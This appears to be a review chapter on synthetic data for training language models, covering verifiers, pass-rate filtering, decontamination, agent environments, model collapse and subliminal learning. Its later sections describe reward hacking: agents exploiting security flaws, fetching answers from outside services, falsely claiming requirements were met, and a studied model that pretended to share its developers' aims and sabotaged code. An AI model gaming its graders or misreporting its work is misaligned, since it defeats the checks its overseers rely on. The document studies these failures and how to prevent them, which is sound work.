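For SFT, a verifier may contribute little. OpenThoughts got no benefit from filtering answers for its small student. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained the much larger models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which have up to 375 billion parameters, mostly on unverified traces. The team used nearly all the traces that passed checks of format and behavior, and repeated the correct ones in the last phase of training. The team thinks a trace with a wrong result can still teach a model to plan, explore and recover from mistakes.

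In RLVR, by contrast, the model learns only from the verifier's verdicts. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong and the verifier accepts one by mistake. DeepSeek's formula gives that attempt a value of +3.87, more than twice the +1.73 it gave each right attempt when 4 of 16 were right. Training then makes the wrong attempt more likely, and the effect grows if the verifier repeats the mistake.

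Random mistakes do less harm. With the verifier from the example, a right attempt earns 0.95 on average and a wrong one 0.10. The difference is

*J* = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate = 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.85.

As long as *J* is above zero, correct attempts earn higher rewards than wrong ones on average, and grading mistakes mainly slow the learning. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed.

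Consistent mistakes are more dangerous because a model can learn to cause them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted various errors in the verifier for a simple task. Gupta and Joshi report that when the verifier rewarded the word "python", the model's success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the error. Such outcomes depended on the pattern of the errors and could not be predicted from the overall error rate. Making a verifier more accurate on a fixed set of answers therefore does not guarantee better training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small judge to be more accurate, but the model in training learned to fool it and scored only 55.6, lower than with the original judge.

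### Self-Verified Distillation

In May 2026, Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested whether a model could verify its own answers well enough to learn from them. They took 53,125 mathematics, 26,041 science and 9,168 coding questions from OpenThoughts and removed the answers. No stronger model was involved, and the model could not run its code. It wrote eight solutions to each question and then checked each one in three ways:

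1. **Does it answer the question?** The model reads only the solution, guesses what the question was, and compares its guess with the real question.
2. **Is it free of errors?** The model looks for false facts, miscalculations and faulty logic.
3. **Is it complete and correct?** The model works out its own solution and rejects anything partial or doubtful.

The model ran each check five times, and a solution had to pass all 15 runs. Lee and Liang kept the first accepted solution to each question and fine-tuned the model on these solutions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, which was already a reasoning model.

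| Benchmark | Before | Trained on unfiltered solutions | Trained on verified solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 59.3 | 62.3 | 69.3 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.8 | 56.1 | 60.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.5 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 45.1 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 41.9 |

The average gains were 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in coding. The figures in the paper's abstract are twice as large because they are sums of the gains on the two benchmarks in each subject. The 0.6-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 also improved, with average gains of between 2.1 and 5.0 points in every subject.

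Replacing the check with a single prompt asking whether the answer was correct, also repeated five times, reduced the average gain in mathematics from 8.4 points to 4.9. The gain was also 4.9 points when Lee and Liang trained on every accepted solution instead of one per question, perhaps because easy questions have more accepted solutions and so made up more of the dataset.

The evidence for filtering is strongest in coding. Lee and Liang tried nine combinations of the number of solutions and the number of repeated checks. On the held-out benchmarks, all nine beat unfiltered training in coding, eight in mathematics, and only four in science. The mathematics result also depends heavily on how many times each check is repeated. The AIME score was 69.3 with five repetitions but 61.0 with three, and a year's AIME has only 30 problems.

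Filtering probably helped more here than in OpenThoughts because the model was trained on its own solutions instead of a stronger teacher's. A stronger teacher's trace can contain something new to the model even if the final answer is wrong. A model's own unfiltered solutions only reflect what it already does, so most of the new information comes from choosing which to keep.

The same checks can also improve answers without any training. For each test problem, the model writes up to eight solutions and returns one that passes, which takes up to 168 calls. The fine-tuned models needed one call per problem and scored higher in five of six comparisons.

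### How many attempts a problem needs

Even with a perfect verifier, RLVR needs groups of attempts with different rewards. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, then *n* independent attempts all succeed with probability *pⁿ* and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is therefore

1 − *pⁿ* − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
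|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At a pass rate of 2%, most groups of 8 attempts contain no success to learn from, while most groups of 64 contain at least one. The larger groups take eight times as much computation, so developers usually either reserve them for problems that justify it or look for easier problems.

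False positives can make a problem the model cannot solve look useful for training. If the model never solves a problem but the verifier accepts 10% of its wrong answers, the measured pass rate will be about 10%, and a pass-rate filter cannot detect the error. A group of 8 answers will then include both accepted and rejected ones 57% of the time, and training will reward the wrong answers that were accepted.

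### Filtering by pass rate

Before training, developers commonly run the model several times on each candidate problem and discard the ones that are too easy or too hard. *Act Wisely* (2026), which trains models to use tools with images, makes eight attempts and keeps every problem with both successes and failures. *VeriGraph* (2026), on agents that analyze data, also makes eight attempts but keeps only problems with one to six successes (pass rates between 0.1 and 0.8). *AgentOmnia* (2026) samples problems evenly across pass rates from 0% to 80%, so it keeps some that the model has not yet solved. Some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

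There is little evidence for any exact range. *QUBRIC* (2026), which uses rubrics to train models on open-ended tasks, compared three ranges of pass rates. On a creative writing test, training on problems with pass rates of 20–50% led to a score of 39.5, against 37.1 for 40–60% and 35.1 for 10–30%. On a legal benchmark, the 40–60% range was best, at 42.9, and the other two were within half a point of each other. The hardest range, 10–30%, had fewer than half as many examples, which may explain its weak results.

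A few attempts give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. A problem with a true pass rate of 10% produces no success in eight attempts 43% of the time. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, tested how much this matters with a small Qwen model and 1,023 mathematics problems. They selected the problems with a measured pass rate of at most 10%, then repeated the selection with new attempts. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, only 63% to 73% of the problems selected at least once were selected both times. They estimate that reaching 90% would take 242 attempts per problem. Of 218 problems that had earned no reward in at least one of their training runs, the model solved 116 at least once when given 128 attempts at each. A developer who removes every problem without a success will therefore lose many that the model could learn from.

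Signs of difficulty that take less compute to obtain can be misleading. To find hard mathematics problems for one of its datasets, the K2 Team chose those on which a model had written more than 8,192 tokens. Of the 8.1 million problems selected, 4.5 million were about whether a large number was prime, which is tedious to work out by hand but adds little variety to the training data. After the team removed these, a student model still got most of the remaining problems right on its first try, according to its teacher model.

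Pass rates also change during training. A problem that the model solved 2% of the time may become useful after a few hundred steps, while one it solved half the time may become too easy. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) therefore filters the unused problems again with newer versions of the model. To save computation, it stops testing a problem as soon as the result is clear. For example, one success is enough if the only requirement is a pass rate above zero. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) first selects problems by their past results and then checks them with the current model. Most problems that the second check removed had become too easy.

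### Removing duplicates and test questions

Automatic generation produces many copies and near-copies, which waste computation and give some problems too much weight. To find near-copies, developers can use the same measures as for variety. They can look for shared word sequences and measure embedding similarity to catch rewordings, and AgentOmnia does both.

Removing duplicates can change the mix of tasks in a dataset. The K2 Team generated writing tasks with one to five requirements, such as a word limit. Tasks with a single requirement accounted for about half of the verified responses, but only 22% after the team removed exact duplicates, because there is a limited number of ways to write such a task.

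Decontamination, the removal of training documents that overlap with test questions, uses similar methods. A model trained on test questions can score higher without having become better at reasoning. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of fully open models, introduced a tool that searches the benchmarks for short word sequences from each training document. The K2 Team adapted it. When a document shares 8 consecutive tokens with a test question, the tool extends the match as far as it can and scores the overlap, giving more weight to rare sequences. The team removed 88,625 documents with high scores. Questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its successor MMLU-Pro made up 84.6% of the matches.

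The team acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases and translations. "How many positive divisors of 10! are perfect squares?" and "Count the square numbers that divide 10 factorial" are the same problem, but they share no long sequence of words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how often such duplicates occur. They used embeddings to compare test questions with Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its earlier training data, then had a Gemini model judge the closest matches.

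One study found duplicates in training data for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set and all of those in MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks. Its definition of a duplicate is broad and includes any training item that states the same task or a more general one, so ordinary code for flattening a nested list counts as a duplicate of the MBPP task that asks for it. The best single standard decontamination method caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the methods together caught 10.9%. For MBPP, the combined figure was 0.6%.

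Training on duplicates of some test questions can also raise scores on the others. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. When duplicates were about as rare as in real data, scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. Removing every duplicate of the test questions would therefore still leave an advantage if the training data contained many other questions of the same kind.

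Exact copies of test questions also end up in training data. At least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in one of Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning datasets. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

Contamination can even hide the effect of a bad verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points in one experiment, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, the gains from random rewards mostly disappeared. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, the same model completed 54.6% of the problems from memory, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about how much of the effect is due to memorization. The question matters beyond this experiment because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from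 the Qwen family.

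## Tasks that need tools and a software environment

An agent is a model that uses tools. Its tasks usually involve changing something, such as repairing a program or booking a flight, so a question with a stored answer is not enough to train it. The agent also needs a software setting with tools and data to work in, which developers call an environment.

*AgentOmnia* defines a task by four parts,

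τ = (*E*, *s*₀, *D*, *R*),

where *E* is the environment, *s*₀ its starting state, *D* the instruction and *R* the test of success, or grader. The agent sees part of the current state, takes an action such as running a command, sees the result and chooses its next action. The record of all these steps is a trajectory. In *Skill2Env* (2026), the grader examines the state at the end of the trajectory and returns a score from 0 to 1, so the agent can take any route to get there.

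These parts depend on one another. Rewriting a mathematics problem requires updating at most one stored answer, but *Envs-FORGE* (2026), which generates command-line tasks, has to keep an instruction, data files, a reference solution, tests and a working environment consistent. If it changes only the instruction, the tests may no longer match the revised task.

### A repair task from start to finish

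The most common agent task in the literature is to repair a bug in a code repository, the collection of files that makes up a program. The example below is an illustration. A small online shop has this function:

```
def shipping(total):        # orders of 50 or more ship free
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

A program makes a task by changing `>=` to `>`, so the shop now charges for shipping on an order of exactly 50. The repository already has three tests for the function.

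| Test | Original code | Code with the bug | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order of 20 pays 5 | Passes | Passes | Must still pass |
| An order of 50 pays 0 | Passes | Fails | Must pass |
| An order of 80 pays 0 | Passes | Passes | Must still pass |

Developers call the second test fail-to-pass and the other two pass-to-pass. The complete task is:

- **Starting state:** the repository with the bug, in a container (an isolated copy of an operating system with the necessary software installed).
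- **Tools:** a command line and a file editor.
- **Instruction:** "Orders of exactly 50 are charged for shipping. They should ship free."
- **Grader:** run all three tests, and return 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

An agent that restores `>=` gets 1. An agent that makes all shipping free makes the failing test pass but breaks the first test, so it gets 0. The pass-to-pass tests exist to catch such repairs. An agent that writes `total > 49` also gets 1, because no test covers an order of 49.50, which now wrongly ships free.

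As with mathematics problems built backwards, the builder knows a correct solution from the start, which is to undo the change. The builder also doesn't need to write a grader, because the repository's developers already wrote the tests.

### Mining repository histories

An older approach uses real bugs that people have already fixed. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, users report problems as "issues", and developers propose fixes in "pull requests", sometimes with new tests. A pipeline can restore the code to its state before the fix, use the issue as the instruction, and run the tests to grade the model's fix. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, consists of tasks made this way.

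Few pull requests both resolve an issue and add useful tests, and each old version of a program may need its own old versions of other software. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its December 2025 model, describes how the company collected millions of pairs of issues and pull requests and used rules and a language model to keep only those with a reasonable description, a related fix and tests. An agent then installed the software for each remaining pair and ran the tests with and without the human fix. DeepSeek kept the environment only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing test to fail.

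This produced tens of thousands of working environments in languages including Python, Java and C++, and DeepSeek used 24,667 code tasks for reinforcement learning. If "millions" means at least two million pairs, at most about 1.2% of them became training tasks. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Scale-SWE, which divides the work further by having one agent build the environment, another write tests and a third write the instruction.

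### Inserting bugs

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, reversed the order of the work. They set up one environment for each repository and then created hundreds of bugs inside it:

1. An agent installs a popular Python repository and runs its tests. A person checks the installation, which takes about eight minutes, and keeps the repository if more than 80% of its tests pass.
2. Programs and models propose changes to the code.
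3. The pipeline runs the tests after each change and keeps the change only if it breaks at least one test that used to pass.
4. A model writes the issue from the changed code, one failing test and the test output.

About half of the proposed changes survived the third step, which left 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories. In the median task, six tests failed and the bug affected five lines. To compare ways of making bugs, the researchers fine-tuned a separate 7-billion-parameter student model for each method, using 507 successful repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last column gives each student's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks.

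| How the bug is made | Changes that broke a test | Tasks | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program alters the code, for example by changing an operator | 40.2% | 15,641 | 8.6% |
| A model inserts a bug on request | 56.0% | 17,887 | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 8.8% |
| A model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 9.2% |
| The pipeline combines several bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 | Not compared |

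Asking a model to create a bug broke tests more often than the other ways of making a single bug, but the student model learned least from those bugs. The scores for the other three methods are too close to rank, since each has an error of nearly two points. When a model rewrites a function without being told to break it, its mistakes are more like a programmer's. Students trained with machine-written issues did about as well as those trained with the original issues, scoring 7.7% and 7.8% respectively.

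The whole dataset took about 20 hours of human work and $1,360 in model fees, although the researchers generated issues for only 10,000 of the bugs. The environments take up 295 gigabytes because tasks from the same repository share an environment. Yang and colleagues estimate that the SWE-bench method would need 50 to 150 terabytes for the same number of tasks.

Later projects have tried to make the bugs more natural. In *BugPilot* (2025), a coding agent adds a new feature to one of the SWE-smith repositories, and the pipeline looks for anything the agent broke by accident. These accidental bugs were harder for all three models in the comparison than SWE-smith's bugs or bugs that the same agent had inserted on purpose. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) reverses real fixes to train a model that turns correct code into faulty code. In evaluations, bugs from two versions of this system were judged more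 likely to occur in real development in 55.9% and 61.2% of cases, a modest preference. CLI-Gym, another system in the 2026 survey, extends the idea beyond code repositories by having agents deliberately break a working command-line environment, which the next agent has to repair.

### Writing the tools, data and tasks together

Office work has no public archive like GitHub. Companies keep their customer records and internal systems private, so in pipelines for office tasks, models write the environment as well.

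*Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI's report on its July 2025 model, describes an early system of this kind. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and had models invent over 20,000 more, starting from broad fields such as financial trading and working down to particular applications. The pipeline gave different combinations of tools to thousands of agents and generated tasks for each agent, with a rubric for success. One model played the user. A simulator produced the tools' responses, tracked changes and sometimes made an action fail. A judge model compared each trajectory with the rubric and kept the successful ones, which gave Moonshot tens of thousands of examples for supervised fine-tuning.

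Nobody has to build the 20,000 invented tools, because the simulator only imitates their responses. But an agent can learn from responses that no real system would give. Moonshot acknowledged this limit and, for programming tasks, actually executed the code in a system that could run more than 10,000 isolated environments, or sandboxes, at once.

DeepSeek relied more on real tools. It used four types of task for the reinforcement learning of V3.2.

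| Type of task | Tasks | Environment | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Generated |
| Repairing code | 24,667 | Real | From existing sources |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | From existing sources |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | Generated | Generated |

For the search tasks, DeepSeek had one agent explore an obscure subject on the web and write a question with its answer. Several other agents then tried to answer the question, and DeepSeek kept it only if a checking agent confirmed the original answer and found all the others wrong. This selects hard questions, but the check on the original answer is critical because a false reference answer would also make every correct attempt look wrong.

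An agent built every part of the general tasks. Given a category such as trip planning, it collected data from the web into a database and wrote functions to serve as tools. It then wrote a simple task, a program to solve it and another to verify the solution, and revised the programs until the solution passed. After that, it made the task harder step by step, adding tools as needed. The solving program could reach the data only through the tools, so a passing solution proves that an agent with the same tools can complete the task.

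One of the resulting tasks asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou in which no city, hotel, restaurant or attraction appears twice. The price of the second night's hotel determines how much the traveler can spend on meals and tickets that day, and how highly rated the restaurants must be. As with Sudoku, a valid plan is hard to find but easy to check.

Finally, DeepSeek trained V3.2 on the tasks and kept those that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. Of the thousands of environments that the agent had generated, 1,827 remained, with 4,417 tasks. This filter is lenient, since a task with a true pass rate of 1% has a 63% chance of being kept (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In a sample of 50 of the general tasks, the experimental version of V3.2 solved 12% on the first attempt and GPT-5 solved 62%.

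### The larger pipelines of 2026

Newer systems impose more structure on the tasks. *K2-Horizon* describes a pipeline that starts with only the name of a field, such as flight booking. It generates tools and builds a graph that connects two tools if one supplies information the other needs, as when a flight search returns the flight number needed for booking. The pipeline then picks a path through the graph and writes a task that follows it, so no task can depend on a tool that does not exist. AgentOmnia uses such paths for step-by-step tasks, but it also generates tasks from programs with branches and loops and from optimization problems with many constraints.

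The data in an invented company must also be consistent. A booking for a canceled flight, for instance, could make a task impossible. In *Synthesis Through Simulation* (Ghosh, 2026), an agent creates the records through the simulated company's own software, which rejects anything that breaks its rules. All the data in ten simulated businesses satisfied the rules. This method guarantees that the records are valid, but not that they are realistic, so Ghosh measured realism separately and reports an average of 0.88 for how closely individual values follow the intended distributions.

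*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its September 2026 model, describes training a model to create tasks. DeepSeek rewards the model for tasks that are difficult and free of serious errors, and repeats the training to improve task creation. Employees and partners who use the company's models at work can send back their sessions and the failures they encounter. The pipeline uses these to build imitations of the business software involved and recreate the situations in which the model failed.

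ServiceNow, which sells software for managing business processes, published a related approach on October 2, 2026. Esakkiraja (2026), *AutoSynthData*, starts with an agent that performs poorly in a particular business environment. According to SnipVote's *ServiceNow CoreAI builds AutoSynthData to turn agent failures into training tasks* (2026), a short machine-written summary, the system uses the agent's failures and a stronger teacher's successful trajectories to generate new tasks with verifiers for the same environment. The failures show what the agent needs to practice, while the teacher's trajectories give examples of what can be done with the available tools. As the agent improves, the developer can repeat the process with its remaining failures. A company could use this method to adapt an agent to its own software, where general tasks about trips and online shops would help little.

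The computing needs have also grown. Moonshot reported more than 10,000 simultaneous sandboxes in July 2025, and DeepSeek reported millions 14 months later. DeepSeek fits more than 2,500 sandboxes onto one machine, so each million requires up to 400 machines, in addition to the processors that run and train the model.

### What training on generated tasks gained

The clearest published gain comes from SWE-smith. Yang and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 8,686 of their tasks, and it succeeded in 36% of 17,906 attempts. They kept at most three successful trajectories per task, because repeated examples of easy tasks made the fine-tuned model worse. After fine-tuning on the remaining 5,016 trajectories, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 6.8%. Claude solved 58.2% with the same agent software. The Qwen model learned by imitating Claude, so the experiment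 doesn't show how much it could have learned from the same tasks by trial and error.

As a test, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train an early version of V3.2 only on the generated general tasks, with long reasoning turned off. The model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments it had not seen in training. Reinforcement learning on only the code and search tasks, which were much more numerous, did not improve those scores. The model therefore learned something from the generated tasks that it did not learn from the others, even though DeepSeek had invented both the tools and the problems in them.

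DeepSeek kept its existing training methods for V4.1-Flash. It attributes essentially all the improvement from this stage to better data and environments. This probably overstates the role of the data. The same report shows that scores rose as DeepSeek used more computation for reinforcement learning, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

The largest reported gain for office work comes from *WorkFactory* (2026), a system that turns descriptions of professional work into tasks. Voss (2026), in *WorkPilot Performance Lifted by 112,000 AI Tasks*, reports that it generated 112,686 tasks in 612 occupations. Fine-tuning on the resulting trajectories raised a 35-billion-parameter model from 879 to 1,565 on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks that uses Elo ratings, as in chess. By the standard Elo formula, a lead of 686 points means winning

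1 / (1 + 10^(−686/400)) ≈ 98%

of comparisons with the untrained model. Voss notes that the gain on kinds of work outside the training data is untested.

### How a flawed grader teaches cheating

Reward hacking means getting a high score from the grader without doing what the task intended. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. In a question-and-answer task, a model can hack the reward only by writing a response that a faulty verifier accepts. An agent can also act on its surroundings, so it may find a solution that the builder left behind by mistake or interfere with the grading software.

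Reinforcement learning then turns occasional cheating into frequent cheating. Suppose a model repairs a difficult bug in 10% of its honest attempts, and a flaw in the grader gives a certain kind of cheat the full reward of 1. If the model cheats in 20 of 1,000 attempts, it earns 20 rewards by cheating and 98 by honest work. Training still favors cheating, because a cheating attempt earns 1 and an honest one earns only 0.1 on average. For a bug that the model can repair 90% of the time, the difference is only 0.1, so training favors cheating much less strongly. Hard tasks therefore need the most reliable graders, as hard mathematics problems do.

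The usual quality checks can miss cheating. Running the reference solution confirms that the grader accepts a correct result, and running the tests on the untouched starting state confirms that it rejects an agent that does nothing. Neither check shows whether the grader rejects an agent that cheats. A pass-rate filter does not help either, since one successful cheat in 100 attempts would keep an impossible task in the dataset.

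DeepSeek reports frequent attempts at reward hacking during the training of V4.1-Flash. Some agents exploited recently disclosed security flaws in the software around them, and some obtained answers through outside services. Others deleted files the system needed and crashed their environments, apparently by accident. As models get better at programming, they get better at finding weaknesses the environment's builder did not anticipate.

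### Finding the flaws first

In DeepSeek's coding pipeline, one agent designs a task, and a second sets it up in a container and removes anything that could reveal the solution. Several other agents then attempt the task. An inspecting agent reads their trajectories along with the environment and looks for factual errors, tests that do not match the instruction, and ways to cheat. If it finds a flaw, a repair agent fixes the task and the process starts again. DeepSeek also rechecks old tasks whenever it uses them in a new training run, because a stronger model may discover a cheat that earlier ones missed.

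Trajectories need to be read because a score alone can't distinguish a repair from a cheat. But the inspector is a model and can make mistakes. DeepSeek also restricts the files and network connections that each sandbox can use. These restrictions can stop cheats that no inspector has noticed, but only if the cheat involves leaving the intended workspace. An agent that crashes its environment fails the task, and the training system receives a separate signal about the damage.

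Moonshot checked for a different kind of cheating when training Kimi K2. On tasks that involved following detailed instructions, a separate step looked for responses that falsely claimed to have met a requirement. Without this check, a judge model could accept a confident claim as evidence.

Barber and Denain's interviewees said that even with such methods, a robust grader takes many rounds of revision. They also said that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but still considered it a top concern.

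### Whether the habit spreads

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can also behave worse on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments with exploitable graders. The model learned to cheat, and in other tests it also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage code. Ordinary safety training with chat prompts corrected its behavior in chat tests, but the problems persisted in agent tasks.

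When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the bad behavior in other tests largely disappeared. One interpretation is that the bad behavior comes from learning to do something the model has reason to regard as forbidden. The researchers had supplied information about cheating and chosen vulnerable environments, so the experiment shows that cheating can lead to bad behavior elsewhere, but not how often it does so in ordinary training.

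Cheating can also pass from one model to another through training data. When a lab runs supervised fine-tuning on another model's successful reinforcement-learning attempts, those attempts can include cheats that a flawed grader marked as successes. The new model may then learn to cheat even if it was never trained with that grader.

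## What a student inherits from machine-written data

When a student learns to cheat from another model's attempts, someone inspecting the data could find the cheats. Machine-written data can also change a student in ways that no single example reveals. Of these changes, researchers have studied the gradual loss of variety the longest.

### How repeated copying loses rare cases

Model collapse is the decline of models that learn from the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, traced it mainly to sampling. Suppose one type of problem makes up a share *q* of what a model writes, and the next model trains on *M* samples. The chance that the samples contain no problem of that type is

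(1 − *q*)ᴹ,

which is about 37% for a type that occurs once in 10,000 problems and a training set of 10,000. If the type is missing, the next model can't learn it from the data and is unlikely to write it. Common types survive, so each generation covers a little less than the one before. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

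To test the effect on language, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. They then split the articles into 64-token blocks and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each one. The next generation trained on that output, and so on. Later generations predicted real articles less well. They wrote more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church builders, the fifth generation wrote about something that "had been translated into more than 100" languages. The decline was minor when each generation's training data also included a random 10% of the real data.

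### When collapse does not appear

The worst results came from replacing the old data in every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping all the data. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on a large set of children's stories and had each model write a new set of the same size. Prediction error rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the benefit came from keeping a fixed original set and did not depend on humans having written it.

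For a simple linear model, the researchers could work out the error mathematically. The table counts it in units of the first round's error.

| Each new model trains on | Error added in round *i* | Total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic set | 1 | 100 |
| Only synthetic data, but *i* times as much | about 1/*i* | about 5.2 |
| All data so far, including the original | at most 1/*i*² | at most 1.64 |

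The first two totals keep growing, while the third never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Researchers still disagree about whether real data prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result in which collapse persists in mixed data and another paper arguing that accumulation only delays it. The dispute is partly about definitions. In their mathematical work, Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, so a model that settles at a somewhat worse level does not count.

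Filtering can also prevent collapse, as *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argued. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), Yi, Liu and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Without a filter, the digits degenerated badly. When a verifier rejected poor digits, the results became about as sharp as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

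The verifier helps by bringing in outside information, and that information also limits how much it can help. In Yi and colleagues' mathematical model, repeated filtering pulls the generator toward the verifier's estimate of what is correct. A stricter verifier changes how fast this happens but not where the generator ends up. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. Over many rounds, a mathematics pipeline that can only compare final numbers would probably drift toward problems with numerical answers.

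Most reasoning pipelines avoid the conditions for collapse because they take many of their questions from people or documents and usually check the answers. DeepSeek also went back to the original base model before its main round of fine-tuning. R-Zero, which wrote and graded its own questions, came closer to collapse.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A single round of training can transfer something more specific. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data that has no visible connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment:

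1. A system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the cat prompt, and ask it for its favorite animal.

The effect can be large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a million lists from a copy of the same model that favored cats named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The effect can also depend heavily on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues raised one student's rate of answering "wolf" from 8.9% to 50.4%, but the rate was 12.9% when they left out the system prompt that had accompanied the training data.

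Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. While a model reads a prompt *x*, it computes a long list of internal values, *h*(*x*). The cat prompt shifts these values in a fairly constant direction,

*v* = average over prompts of [*h*(cat prompt + *x*) − *h*(neutral prompt + *x*)].

This shift makes the teacher more likely to mention cats and also slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student that learns to imitate the numbers acquires a similar shift, which makes it favor cats too if it is a copy of the same model. When Blank and colleagues removed *v* from the teacher but left the cat prompt in place, students trained on its numbers showed almost no preference for cats.

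In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred traits more consequential than a fondness for cats. They trained a teacher to count letters in text and had it answer 11,000 everyday instructions, leaving out anything about counting or spelling. A student trained on these answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, trained on number lists, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with male names.

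The researchers also steered a teacher model to cheat in a chess environment. A student trained on number lists that this teacher generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. Students of ordinary or randomly steered teachers cheated in at most 7.3%. A tendency to cheat can therefore pass from teacher to student through data that contains no cheating.

The chess and French students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which a text dataset does not include. The letter-counting student learned from the text alone.

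### Whether teacher and student must share a base model

In the original experiments, number lists passed a trait from teacher to student only when both came from the same base model. Blank and colleagues' explanation fits this result, because the same internal direction can have different effects in different models. Later tests found exceptions. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the Llama student trained on the same lists as the Qwen student. It named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent of its answers afterward.

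*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examined which shared features matter, using small models whose developers had varied the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training data. The table gives the share of students that favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those students.

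| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting values, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting values, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

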